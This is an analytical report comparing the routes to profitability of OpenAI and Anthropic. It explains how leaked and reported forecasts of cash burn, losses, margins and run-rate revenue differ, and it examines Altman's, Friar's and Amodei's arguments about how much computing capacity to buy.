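# OpenAI's and Anthropic's paths to profitability, as reported in February 2026

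## What the reports said and what the terms mean

At the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were the two most valuable AI start-ups in the world, and both spent far more than they earned. According to news reports in February 2026, OpenAI did not expect to become cash-flow positive before 2030, and Anthropic was aiming to break even as early as 2028. A company is cash-flow positive when it takes in more cash over a period than it pays out. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, a summary on an AI news site, gives both dates. Neither company had published accounts at the time. The dates come from forecasts the companies showed to investors, which reporters obtained or heard about from unnamed sources.

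OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes the chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 910 million weekly users in early 2026. Sam Altman runs the company, and Microsoft is a major shareholder and its largest supplier of computing power. Late in 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the change greatly affected its accounts.

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, left OpenAI after a feud with Altman and started the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others. It too is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. In late 2025, Anthropic got about 80% of its revenue from business customers, while OpenAI's largest source was consumers.

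### Where the two dates came from

The comparison goes back to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI*, published on 10 November 2025. The newspaper had obtained financial documents that both companies gave investors that summer. Anthropic expected to "break even for the first time in 2028". OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion that year, roughly three-quarters of its revenue. It did not expect a profit until 2030, after burning about 14 times as much cash as Anthropic. Others who repeat the comparison tend to omit two of the article's qualifications. The newspaper used Anthropic's base case rather than its more optimistic forecasts, and OpenAI's figures predated a string of computing deals that Altman put at up to $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI's spending forecasts were therefore probably already too low when the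 article came out.

The Information, a subscription news site, reported newer Anthropic forecasts on 27 January 2026. Anthropic had raised its revenue projections but now expected to turn cash-flow positive in 2028, a year later than it had previously projected. Its costs were growing faster than its sales. Those costs included training (building a model, including research experiments) and inference (running a finished model to answer users).

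On 20 February, several outlets reported on OpenAI's forecasts. The Information, again working from financial forecasts, reported that OpenAI expected about 27% more revenue over the next five years than it had before, but also $111 billion more cash burn through 2030, which more than doubled the earlier total. OpenAI planned to spend $665 billion on running and training its AI. CNBC first reported another figure from the same outlook, revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, Ghaffary (2026) attributed that figure to one anonymous source. In Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says*, Babu and Rooprai (2026) also relied on one unnamed source, and credited CNBC for the revenue forecast. "Compute" here means the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI models.

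The same person may have spoken to both Bloomberg and Reuters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. Both gave a figure of $600 billion, while The Information gave $665 billion, which may include more kinds of cost.

The Journal's article and The Information's January and February reports are based on company forecasts, while Bloomberg and Reuters each rely on one person's account. The Decoder's article retells The Information's and includes a useful table of OpenAI's forecasts by year. It gives no separate source for the Anthropic date. It also doesn't specify what would break even in 2028, which matters because a company like OpenAI can report several very different losses for the same year.

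### One year, three losses

OpenAI's 2025 is the best example available because figures from its audited accounts later leaked. Ed Zitron, an independent journalist and a harsh critic of the AI companies' finances, published them line by line in June 2026. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, he wrote that he had viewed the documents and that the Financial Times had independently verified them. The newspaper's own article, *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*, reports only that Zitron shared the numbers and that people familiar with the matter confirmed them. OpenAI declined to comment.

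The article gives revenue, total spending, the two largest kinds of overhead and the loss attributable to OpenAI, all in round numbers that match Zitron's. It omits the operating loss, which readers can calculate by subtraction, and the full net loss, for which Zitron is the only first-hand source. In its series of financial analyses, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors treats the accounts as "reported, not filed", which seems the right label.

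| OpenAI, 2025 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −7.50 |
| Research and development | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −5.73 |
| General and administrative | −1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **−20.92** |
| Change in value of convertible interests and warrants | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items (by subtraction) | +2.12 |
| **Net loss** | **−60.35** |
| Share of the loss allocated to other holders | +21.82 |
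| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−38.53** |

The *operating loss* is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. It came to $20.9 billion. More than half of the $34 billion in costs was research and development, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. Zitron thinks most of that payment was for training models.

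The *net loss* is the loss after all income and expenses are counted. Nearly all of the difference between $20.9 billion and $60.4 billion comes from a single charge that took no cash out of the company. Before the restructuring, OpenAI's investors held rights that could convert into equity instead of ordinary shares. The Financial Times explains that American accounting rules treat such rights as a liability, which the company must revalue as its own valuation changes. OpenAI's valuation rose, so the liability grew, and the company recorded the increase as a loss. The newspaper's source did not expect the charge to recur after the restructuring.

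The same source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, while Zitron's figures put it at $41.55 billion. Perhaps the lower number is only the part attributed to OpenAI after the allocation to other holders, but neither source explains the difference. The largest part of that allocation was $17.87 billion. The 2024 accounts had a smaller item of the same kind, $3.74 billion, and Zitron wrote that its meaning was unclear. Because of the allocation, reports can give "OpenAI's net loss" for 2025 as either $60 billion or $39 billion.

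Anthropic's 2025 net loss was also much larger than its operating loss. In *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, Almazora (2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The net loss was $42 billion. In *We must pay Google the difference*, Dina (2026) attributes $34 billion of it to an accounting charge.

*Cash burn* is the amount by which cash paid out exceeds cash received from the business, before any new funding. OpenAI's was about $8 billion in 2025, much less than its operating loss, which includes expenses that OpenAI did not pay in cash. The company gave staff shares as part of their pay and used computing credits from Microsoft. The Financial Times' source excluded these items and the revaluation charge and arrived at a loss of $8 billion. This equals the reported cash burn, but the two need not match exactly, because cash burn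 also depends on when bills fall due. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had liabilities to Microsoft of $3.64 billion, some of which was presumably cost it had booked but not yet paid. Equipment has the opposite timing, because the cash is paid at purchase but the accounts spread the cost over several years.

Which loss to use depends on the question. Cash burn shows how fast a company is using up its funding, but it probably makes OpenAI's 2025 look better than it was, because OpenAI will have to pay for the computing its credits covered once they run out. The operating loss better shows whether customers pay enough to cover the whole cost of the business, including the cost to existing shareholders of giving shares to staff. The net loss for 2025 mostly reflects a rise in OpenAI's valuation.

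Companies often add a fourth version, the *adjusted* operating profit or loss, which leaves out costs they choose. Anthropic leaves out staff pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. In the third quarter of 2026, leaving these out turned an operating loss of 3% of revenue into an adjusted profit of 15%.

### Margins and run-rates

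*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies is mainly inference. It excludes training costs, so a company can have a healthy gross margin and still lose a lot of money. Babu and Rooprai, citing The Information, report that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

OpenAI's audited accounts show a gross margin of about 43% (cost of revenue of $7.5 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion), up from 28% in 2024 ($2.65 billion on $3.7 billion). That is a rise of about fourteen points, whereas the adjusted margin fell by seven. The adjusted figure must classify costs differently, possibly because of how it treats people who use ChatGPT for free. Anthropic has calculated its own margin both with and without non-paying users. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives the 2025 projections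 as 47% with them and 50% without. A leaked gross margin is therefore hard to compare with another company's, or even with one from the same company's accounts.

*Annualized revenue*, or run-rate revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, in the simplest case one month's sales times twelve. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts a run-rate of $65 billion back to about $5.4 billion a month. When sales are growing quickly, the run-rate is far higher than the company's revenue in any actual year. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI's revenue for that year was $13.07 billion. Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion.

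Mixing run-rate and annual revenue can distort comparisons. In an article on Anthropic, The Decoder compared OpenAI's expected run-rate of $20 billion with Anthropic's full-year revenue forecast and reported that OpenAI was more than four times as large. OpenAI's actual 2025 revenue was a little under three times Anthropic's, and its run-rate was a little over twice Anthropic's.

The losses get mixed up as well:

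- Babu and Rooprai wrote that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025. That was the cash burn. Its costs were $34 billion.
- Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, a retelling of the Journal's report for Fortune, called a forecast cash burn of $9 billion a "net loss". Smith then worked out that OpenAI was spending $1.69 for each dollar of revenue. The audited accounts give about $2.60.
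- The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* described the $8 billion as the operating loss, which was in fact more than twice that.
- The Decoder's list of key points on OpenAI calls the $665 billion of planned spending "cash burn". The years of negative cash flow in its own table, 2026 to 2029, add up to $218 billion.
- Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, divided OpenAI's cash of about $25 billion by its operating loss and concluded that the money would last about a year. At the 2025 rate of cash burn it would have lasted three. At the rate forecast for 2026 the answer is about one year again, so the conclusion holds up better than the method.

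### Whether 2028 and 2030 measure the same thing

OpenAI's date is fairly clear. The February 2026 forecasts show its cash flow turning positive in 2030, at $39 billion. The Journal used the phrase "turning a profit" for the same year, without specifying a measure.

Anthropic's date is harder to interpret because the Journal did not define "break even" either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges*, looking back in 2026, described the summer 2025 guidance as no full-year profit until at least 2028, which would mean the date refers to profit. Six days before the Journal's article, The Information (2025) had reported that Anthropic expected to be cash-flow positive as soon as 2027. Perhaps the company expected positive cash flow first and profit a year later, which would be unsurprising in a business that pays some of its costs in shares.

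The two November reports may instead describe different scenarios, and the evidence for this explanation is somewhat better. The earlier story drew on Anthropic's "most optimistic" forecasts, which one person with knowledge of the company's finances described to The Information. The Journal used the base case, in which Anthropic would still burn cash equal to 9% of its revenue in 2027, so its cash flow could not turn positive before 2028 either.

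The January 2026 report explicitly uses cash flow, so it is the best source for comparing 2028 with 2030, because both dates then refer to cash flow. The comparison is still inexact because "cash-flow positive" can refer to either cash flow from operations or free cash flow, which also subtracts money spent on equipment and buildings. The scenarios may also differ, since the January report has Anthropic's 2026 sales reaching "as much as" $18 billion, which reads like the top of a range.

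Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 show how much the choice of measure can matter. The company had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Over the same period, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Forecasts as sales documents

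Both companies made these forecasts for prospective investors. In February 2026 OpenAI was negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion, and bankers expected Anthropic to sell shares to the public as soon as late that year. Investors who pay a very high price for a company with large losses are paying for its results in later years, which nobody can check at the time of the sale. The Journal noted that private companies often disclose revenue when it is growing fast, but not their other financial figures.

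The forecasts don't necessarily understate every cost, since a company asking for $100 billion has to show what it would spend the money on, and misleading investors carries legal risk even in a private sale. They are more likely to be too optimistic about revenue and about cash flow turning positive in the final years. Whoever reports the results also has some freedom to choose which forecast to compare them with. Reuters' source said that OpenAI's 2025 revenue had beaten a projection of $10 billion, while The Decoder reported that it had beaten a different forecast by just $100 million.

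Both companies' forecasts of 2025 revenue, made during that year, were close. In summer 2025, OpenAI projected $13 billion, and its accounts later showed $13.07 billion. Anthropic's revenue fell between its base case of $4.2 billion and its optimistic case of $4.7 billion, nearer the optimistic one. Forecasts of when the companies would reach positive cash flow have been less stable. OpenAI expected to do so in 2029 as of early 2025, but by autumn it expected 2030. Anthropic's date moved from 2027 to 2028, although part of that move may only reflect a change of scenario.

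Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is a stronger source. The company filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, and investors who buy the shares can sue over material errors in it. The regulator does not vouch for its accuracy, as stated on the cover page, but the accounts for completed years are audited. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is still a set of leaked figures.

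## OpenAI's case for spending ahead of revenue

OpenAI's executives describe the company's losses as a choice. In a December 2025 podcast that Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI’s Bet On Profitability* transcribes in part, Altman said the company would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing by so much. A model costs the same to train however many people use it, while inference grows with use and brings in money. Altman expected inference to become so large a part of OpenAI's computing that it "eventually subsumes the training expense".

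Spending ahead of revenue will work only if OpenAI finds customers for far more computing capacity than it has now. Altman and Friar, the chief financial officer, argue that the customers already exist and that OpenAI lacks the capacity to serve them.

### Whether more compute brings more revenue

Friar (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's website. She compared the company's compute with its annualized revenue for three years, measuring compute in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. One gigawatt would supply about 830,000 American homes, by the ratio that Babu and Rooprai used for OpenAI's later plans.

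| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion, calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over 20 | about 10.5 |

OpenAI's compute grew 9.5 times in two years and its annualized revenue grew 10 times. Friar concluded that the company's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that the company would have won customers faster with more compute.

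The ratio is strikingly steady, but it can't show whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. Any two quantities that roughly triple every year will stay in proportion, even if neither causes the other, and three years is a very short record. Revenue may also come first and pay for the compute. Friar has described that too. She wrote in her post that revenue funds "the next wave of compute", and she said in an interview with the fund manager T. Rowe Price that OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT subscription to pay for compute. Or a better model might raise both by attracting customers and the investors who pay for data centres. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 allegedly slowed the growth in ChatGPT's users and that its successors revived it, changes that have little to do with computing capacity.

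Another problem is that the compute figures cover all of OpenAI's computing, much of which went to training. If a shortage of inference capacity held sales back, revenue should be compared with the capacity that served customers, but Friar did not give that figure.

Direct signs of rationing are better evidence. In November 2025 Altman wrote that shortages were already forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit products and delay features, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2025), but this is an executive's account of his own company. OpenAI's purchases are more persuasive, because a company with idle chips would not have bought expensive capacity at short notice. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did so in 2025 because demand for ChatGPT and the API (the connection through which developers use its models) exceeded expectations.

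In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim quotes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026. On that estimate, Anthropic ended 2025 with about $6.4 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt, well below OpenAI's figure. By early April, its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $30 billion. Its capacity is unlikely to have grown as fast, since even the top of OpenAI's range has it less than tripling over the whole year. Revenue per gigawatt probably more than doubled in about three months, so the steady $10 billion per gigawatt in Friar's figures is not a fixed rule for the industry. Anthropic did run into limits, though, and Kim, who thought OpenAI's larger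 bet on compute was the right one, found Claude often unusable because of high demand.

Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Hits Core Targets Despite Stretch Goals*, Friar replied that if anything was slowing OpenAI down, it was a lack of compute, not demand. But OpenAI had just told investors that it had more compute than Anthropic and that its lead was growing. A shortage doesn't explain why customers chose Anthropic, unless OpenAI was using too much of its compute on training and free users.

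A lack of compute probably limited OpenAI's sales in 2025, but that doesn't mean customers will buy all the capacity the company builds by 2030. Altman partly accepted this point on the podcast, saying that doubts would be reasonable if OpenAI had a lot of compute it could not sell at a profit. But in a post that Smith quotes, he called the risk of too little computing power "more significant and more likely" than the risk of too much. Friar says OpenAI guards against overbuilding by committing money in stages, as demand appears.

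### What a lead in users is worth

OpenAI treats the cost of serving free ChatGPT users as an investment in an audience it can earn from later, through advertising and shopping commissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reports that the company had projected revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and $15 in 2030, with two billion people using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI expected gross margins on this business to reach 80 to 85%, about the level of Meta's advertising.

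Free users were forecast to bring in about $110 billion between 2026 and 2030. If the top margin applied from the first year, that would produce at most $94 billion of gross profit. The same forecasts had OpenAI burning $115 billion through 2029, so free users alone could pay back most of the losses, which makes years of losses look less reckless.

The calculation only works if users stay and their number keeps rising. By February 2026 OpenAI was aiming for 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, three times the number it had then, and it had already missed its target of one billion by the end of 2025. According to Bloomberg's summary of the Journal's April report, the rate at which subscribers leave remained a challenge.

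### Whether OpenAI could break even if it chose to

In November 2025 Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that she was "not overly focused on a break-even moment today". She said OpenAI's margins were healthy enough to break even "by pulling back on investment" if she had to, the newspaper reported in *OpenAI Isn’t Yet Working Toward an IPO* (2025). Altman had made a stronger claim in August, at a dinner with reporters. "We're profitable on inference," he said, and without the cost of training OpenAI would be "a very profitable company", according to a quotation posted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025).

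According to the leaked accounts for 2025, OpenAI would not have been "very profitable" on an operating basis even if it had spent nothing on research and development. Revenue of $13.07 billion less the $7.50 billion cost of revenue leaves $5.57 billion, which fits Altman's remark about inference. Subtracting the $7.30 billion spent on sales, marketing and administration leaves an operating loss of about $1.7 billion.

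Friar's claim is more plausible, at least on a cash basis. OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025, and during the year it expected to spend more than $9 billion on training. Without any training, it might have taken in slightly more cash than it spent, and the company could also have cut marketing.

It is unclear how long OpenAI would have stayed ahead. Customers leave for better models, as its missed targets suggest, and in December 2026 *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported another slowdown after a weak release. A company in this position can't stop training for long without losing the revenue that made it profitable. It might instead let spending on training grow more slowly than sales, and OpenAI's forecasts rely on this happening in the last years of the decade.

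### Three forecasts in a year

The Decoder's table of OpenAI's projected cash flow brings together three sets of forecasts that The Information reported. Minus signs mark cash burn, and the last row is the sum.

| Year ($ billion) | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
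| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| **2025–2030** | **+7** | **−78** | **−187** |

At the start of 2025, OpenAI expected to have earned back its losses by the end of 2030, with $7 billion left over. A year later, it expected to be $187 billion short. The second revision to its forecast added $109 billion of net burn, which matches the reported $111 billion allowing for rounding, and made the total net burn about 2.4 times as large.

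Across successive forecasts, OpenAI raised its projected cash burn in the worst year from $20 billion to $85 billion but kept its projected 2030 surplus at about $40 billion. It did so by raising its 2030 revenue forecast from roughly $174 billion to $200 billion and then to more than $280 billion. OpenAI's planners may have found new sales to match each new cost, but the forecasts would also follow this pattern if the company had settled on the 2030 surplus first.

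OpenAI plans to spend $665 billion, and customers' payments cover most of it. Some retellings mistakenly call the whole amount cash burn. The Information reported that the burn would more than double with an increase of $111 billion, but an increase of that size would have raised a total to $665 billion by only a fifth.

OpenAI's autumn revenue forecasts for 2026 to 2030 add up to $535 billion, and the February ones were about 27% higher, or roughly $680 billion. Adding the net burn of $179 billion for those five years gives a rough total of $860 billion in spending. Of that, $665 billion is for training and running models, and the remaining $195 billion or so is for staff, marketing and everything else.

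In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI projected revenue of about $840 billion for 2026 to 2030, compute and infrastructure spending of about $856 billion, and negative free cash flow of $278 billion. These figures come from *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report.

### From an $85 billion burn to a $39 billion surplus

In February 2026 OpenAI expected its revenue to grow from $13.1 billion in 2025 to $30 billion in 2026 and $62 billion in 2027. It expected more than $280 billion in 2030, over 21 times its 2025 revenue. Annual growth would slow from about 130% in 2026 to an average of 65% after 2027.

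The February reports give no revenue for 2028 and 2029. If the five-year total is about $680 billion, those two years add up to a little over $300 billion. The split between them in the next table is an estimate that assumes growth slows gradually. The last column is revenue minus cash flow, a rough measure of what OpenAI would spend.

| Year ($ billion) | Revenue | Cash flow | Implied cash paid out |
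| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 13 | −8 | 21 |
| 2026 | 30 | −25 | 55 |
| 2027 | 62 | −57 | 119 |
| 2028 | about 120 | −85 | about 205 |
| 2029 | about 185 | −51 | about 235 |
| 2030 | over 280 | +39 | about 240 |

OpenAI's cash flow has to improve by $124 billion between 2028 and 2030. Revenue rises by about $160 billion in that period, while payments rise by only about $35 billion. If 2028 revenue were $10 billion higher or lower, the rise in payments would be $25 billion or $45 billion, which makes little difference. Payments more than double in 2026 and again in 2027, but almost stop growing in 2030, while revenue grows by half.

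Most of the spending restraint has to come from training. OpenAI planned to spend slightly more on training than its entire revenue in both 2026 and 2027. The rest of the training budget averages about $115 billion a year, which would be about 40% of revenue by 2030 if OpenAI spreads it evenly. The forecasts also assume gross margins of 52 to 67%, up from an adjusted 33% in 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument that compute drives sales. At Friar's ratio of $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, $280 billion requires about 28 gigawatts, and according to the April memo, OpenAI is planning for 30 by 2030. The two plans agree, but they require the company to keep adding capacity very quickly while its payments level off. It could do so if computing gets much cheaper, which Altman expects, or if it moves chips from training to serving customers. Competition might prevent that move,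 because OpenAI can cut back on training only if its rivals do too, or if customers no longer switch providers to get a better model.

OpenAI's margin for error in 2030 is not large. The forecast surplus of $39 billion is about 14% of the forecast revenue of $280 billion, so if costs stayed the same, a 14% revenue shortfall would eliminate it. Some costs would fall with sales, since OpenAI would have fewer requests to answer. Allowing for that, at the forecast gross margins, revenue would have to come in 21 to 27% low to eliminate the surplus. If sales ran one year late, 2030 revenue would be about $185 billion, a third less than planned, and OpenAI would still be burning cash.

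The best evidence for OpenAI's revenue path is its record. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen from it (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft is a major shareholder, but OpenAI's 2025 revenue did beat its forecasts. However, that record covers forecasts made one or two years ahead, and the February revision put nearly all of its extra revenue much later. It added $2 billion of sales through 2027 to the autumn forecasts, and more than $80 billion in 2030 alone. It also added $30 billion of cash burn in 2026 and 2027.

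OpenAI revised the figures again in a July presentation, which projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the presentation's projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion was an improvement on the $305 billion projected in May. It was still about $100 billion worse than the February forecasts for the same years, if both use the same measure of cash flow.

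In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The $85 billion total is close to the $82 billion forecast in February, but more of the burn now falls in 2026. OpenAI also expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Compared with the February forecast, OpenAI would spend about $25 billion more in 2026 and bring in $5 billion more revenue, and its sales would have to triple in 2027 to make up the difference.

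## Anthropic's case for sizing compute to cautious sales forecasts

Dario Amodei expects at least as much from AI as Altman does. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners, was probably one to three years away. He found it hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions of dollars before 2030. When Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute, Amodei replied that he was much less sure how soon the money would follow. He argued that a company could be right about the technology and still go bankrupt because it had ordered its data centres a year too early.

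### Ordering compute before the demand arrives

Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so Anthropic had to choose much of its compute for 2027 by early 2026. Amodei had described the difficulty of planning this far ahead in December 2025 at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. The newsletter Sources reported his figures in *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He said Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $8 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025. (The last figure must be annualized, since actual 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion.) Amodei did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, a spread he called the "cone of uncertainty".

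Amodei worked through an extreme case with Patel. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, and two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend would order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over the five-year contract Amodei assumed. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill.

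Amodei acknowledged that nobody could place such an order, because the world doesn't produce that much compute. But the reasoning also holds at ordinary growth rates, because errors compound. Suppose a company plans for its sales to triple each year and they only double. Its revenue is a third below plan after one year and 56% below after two. A modest mistake about growth therefore costs a company more the earlier it has to order compute.

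Ordering too little compute is also risky, because customers who can't get enough of one company's model will go to a competitor. Amodei told Patel that he accepts some of that risk because a company can recover from lost sales more easily than from bankruptcy. At DealBook he said Anthropic wanted to be "confident even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning an outcome so weak that only one in ten would be worse. He accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks, and told Patel that some of them seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

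OpenAI had deliberately chosen the opposite approach. Smith reported from the Journal's documents that it was spending almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity in case new products or research needed more than planned.

Anthropic was cautious in choosing its compute orders, but the orders were still large. Amodei said the company was spending "somewhat less" than some competitors but an amount comparable to the biggest. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasted the $50 billion that Anthropic had pledged for American data centres with the $200 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026 alone. The comparison is loose, since Amazon rents computing power to many other companies, including Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Anthropic had committed at least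 $475 billion to future cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Anthropic owes much of that whether or not customers use its models.

### What Amodei said about profit

Patel said Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028, just when better AI might make investment most worthwhile. Amodei answered that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand" and that losses come from overestimating it. On its own, the remark seems to mean that profit results from a forecasting mistake.

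Amodei explained it with a simplified company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for research and half to serve customers. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, so the company makes $50 billion, ignoring staff and other costs. The compute bill is fixed in advance, so when demand differs from the forecast, the company can only change how it divides the compute. He gave the figures for an accurate forecast. The other rows below apply his ratio of $3 of revenue to each $1 of compute that serves customers.

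| Demand ($ billion) | Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the forecast | 75 | 25 | 75 | −25 |
| Two-thirds of the forecast | 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| As forecast | 150 | 50 | 50 | +50 |
| One and a half times the forecast | 225 | 75 | 25 | +125 |

Amodei said a little later that Anthropic would be profitable every year if it predicted demand correctly every year, so his first remark overstated the point. He also said that the company stops being profitable once research takes more than half of the compute, but by his own numbers that happens only when research takes two-thirds. His argument supports the narrower claim that unexpected demand raises profit and takes compute away from research, while disappointing demand does the reverse.

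At DealBook, he said that margins determine how much error a company can absorb. In this example, revenue can fall a third short of forecast before the company loses money. That is enough to cover one year in which sales double instead of tripling, but not two.

On this account, 2028 is a forecast of when sales will catch up with the compute Anthropic has already ordered. Managers can't reach profitability by then simply by holding down costs, because most of the bill is already fixed. Amodei called the date "our attempt to do the best we can with investors" and said Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. He also rejected the idea of a business that invests for years and then passes a single turning point. A profit before 2028 would therefore not show that Anthropic had finished investing, and a loss could follow if its next order of compute turned out too large.

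Patel suggested that Anthropic expected profits because it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei disagreed, but his policy does lean that way, because a company that prepares for a 10th-percentile outcome will see demand exceed that outcome about nine times in ten. The margin still leaves room for sales above the forecast. At the ratios in his example, a company that could count on $20 billion of sales could afford $20 billion of compute, which would support $30 billion of sales with half the compute in research, and $60 billion if all of it served customers. This is probably how Anthropic could buy enough for what Amodei called "pretty strong upside worlds", though not for another year of tenfold growth.

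### Why the profits might last

An AI company with good margins on its current model may never make a profit if it has to keep training larger ones. In another simplified example Amodei gave Patel, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. In the year it earns that revenue, the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion that year. The loss comes from the tenfold jump in training costs, and Amodei expects such jumps to end because compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly.

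He also thinks companies will choose to limit their research spending before they reach that ceiling. Raising it from $50 billion to $70 billion a year buys 1.4 times as much compute, which he thinks improves the model only slightly. The extra $20 billion might earn more if the company spent it on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He expects only three or four companies to survive at the frontier, as in cloud computing, where the cost of entry keeps competitors out and profits stay moderate. He referred to the Cournot equilibrium, the economic result that a few firms, each choosing its own output, keep some profit instead of competing it all away.

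Patel objected that a company that stopped training would keep its margins for only about two months, until someone released a better model. He also suggested that a company buying $300 billion of compute a year would fall behind a competitor buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" from the larger purchase but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

The Cournot comparison only partly answers the objection. It explains why a few firms might earn good margins on the answers they sell, but they could still spend those margins competing on research, and Amodei said companies will compete to raise their research budgets. His case depends on the returns to research falling quickly enough that a company can let a richer rival outspend it. If those returns fall slowly, Anthropic could match its compute exactly to its sales and still lose those sales to a rival's better model.

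### How the forecast moved from 2027 to 2028

Anthropic gave investors several scenarios at a time, and news reports often quote only one. The table collects the revenue figures that have become public. Its sources are The Information, The Decoder, Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*, which summarises The Information, and *Anthropic set to become profitable before OpenAI amid AI race* (2025), which retells the base case reported by the Journal. All the figures come from leaked documents or unnamed people.

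| Forecast ($ billion of revenue) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Date given for the end of losses or cash burn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, base case | 2.2 | – | 12 | – | 2027, scenario not stated |
| Early 2025, high case | 3.7 | – | 34.5 | – | 2027, scenario not stated |
| Summer 2025, base case | 4.2 | – | – | – | 2028 ("break even") |
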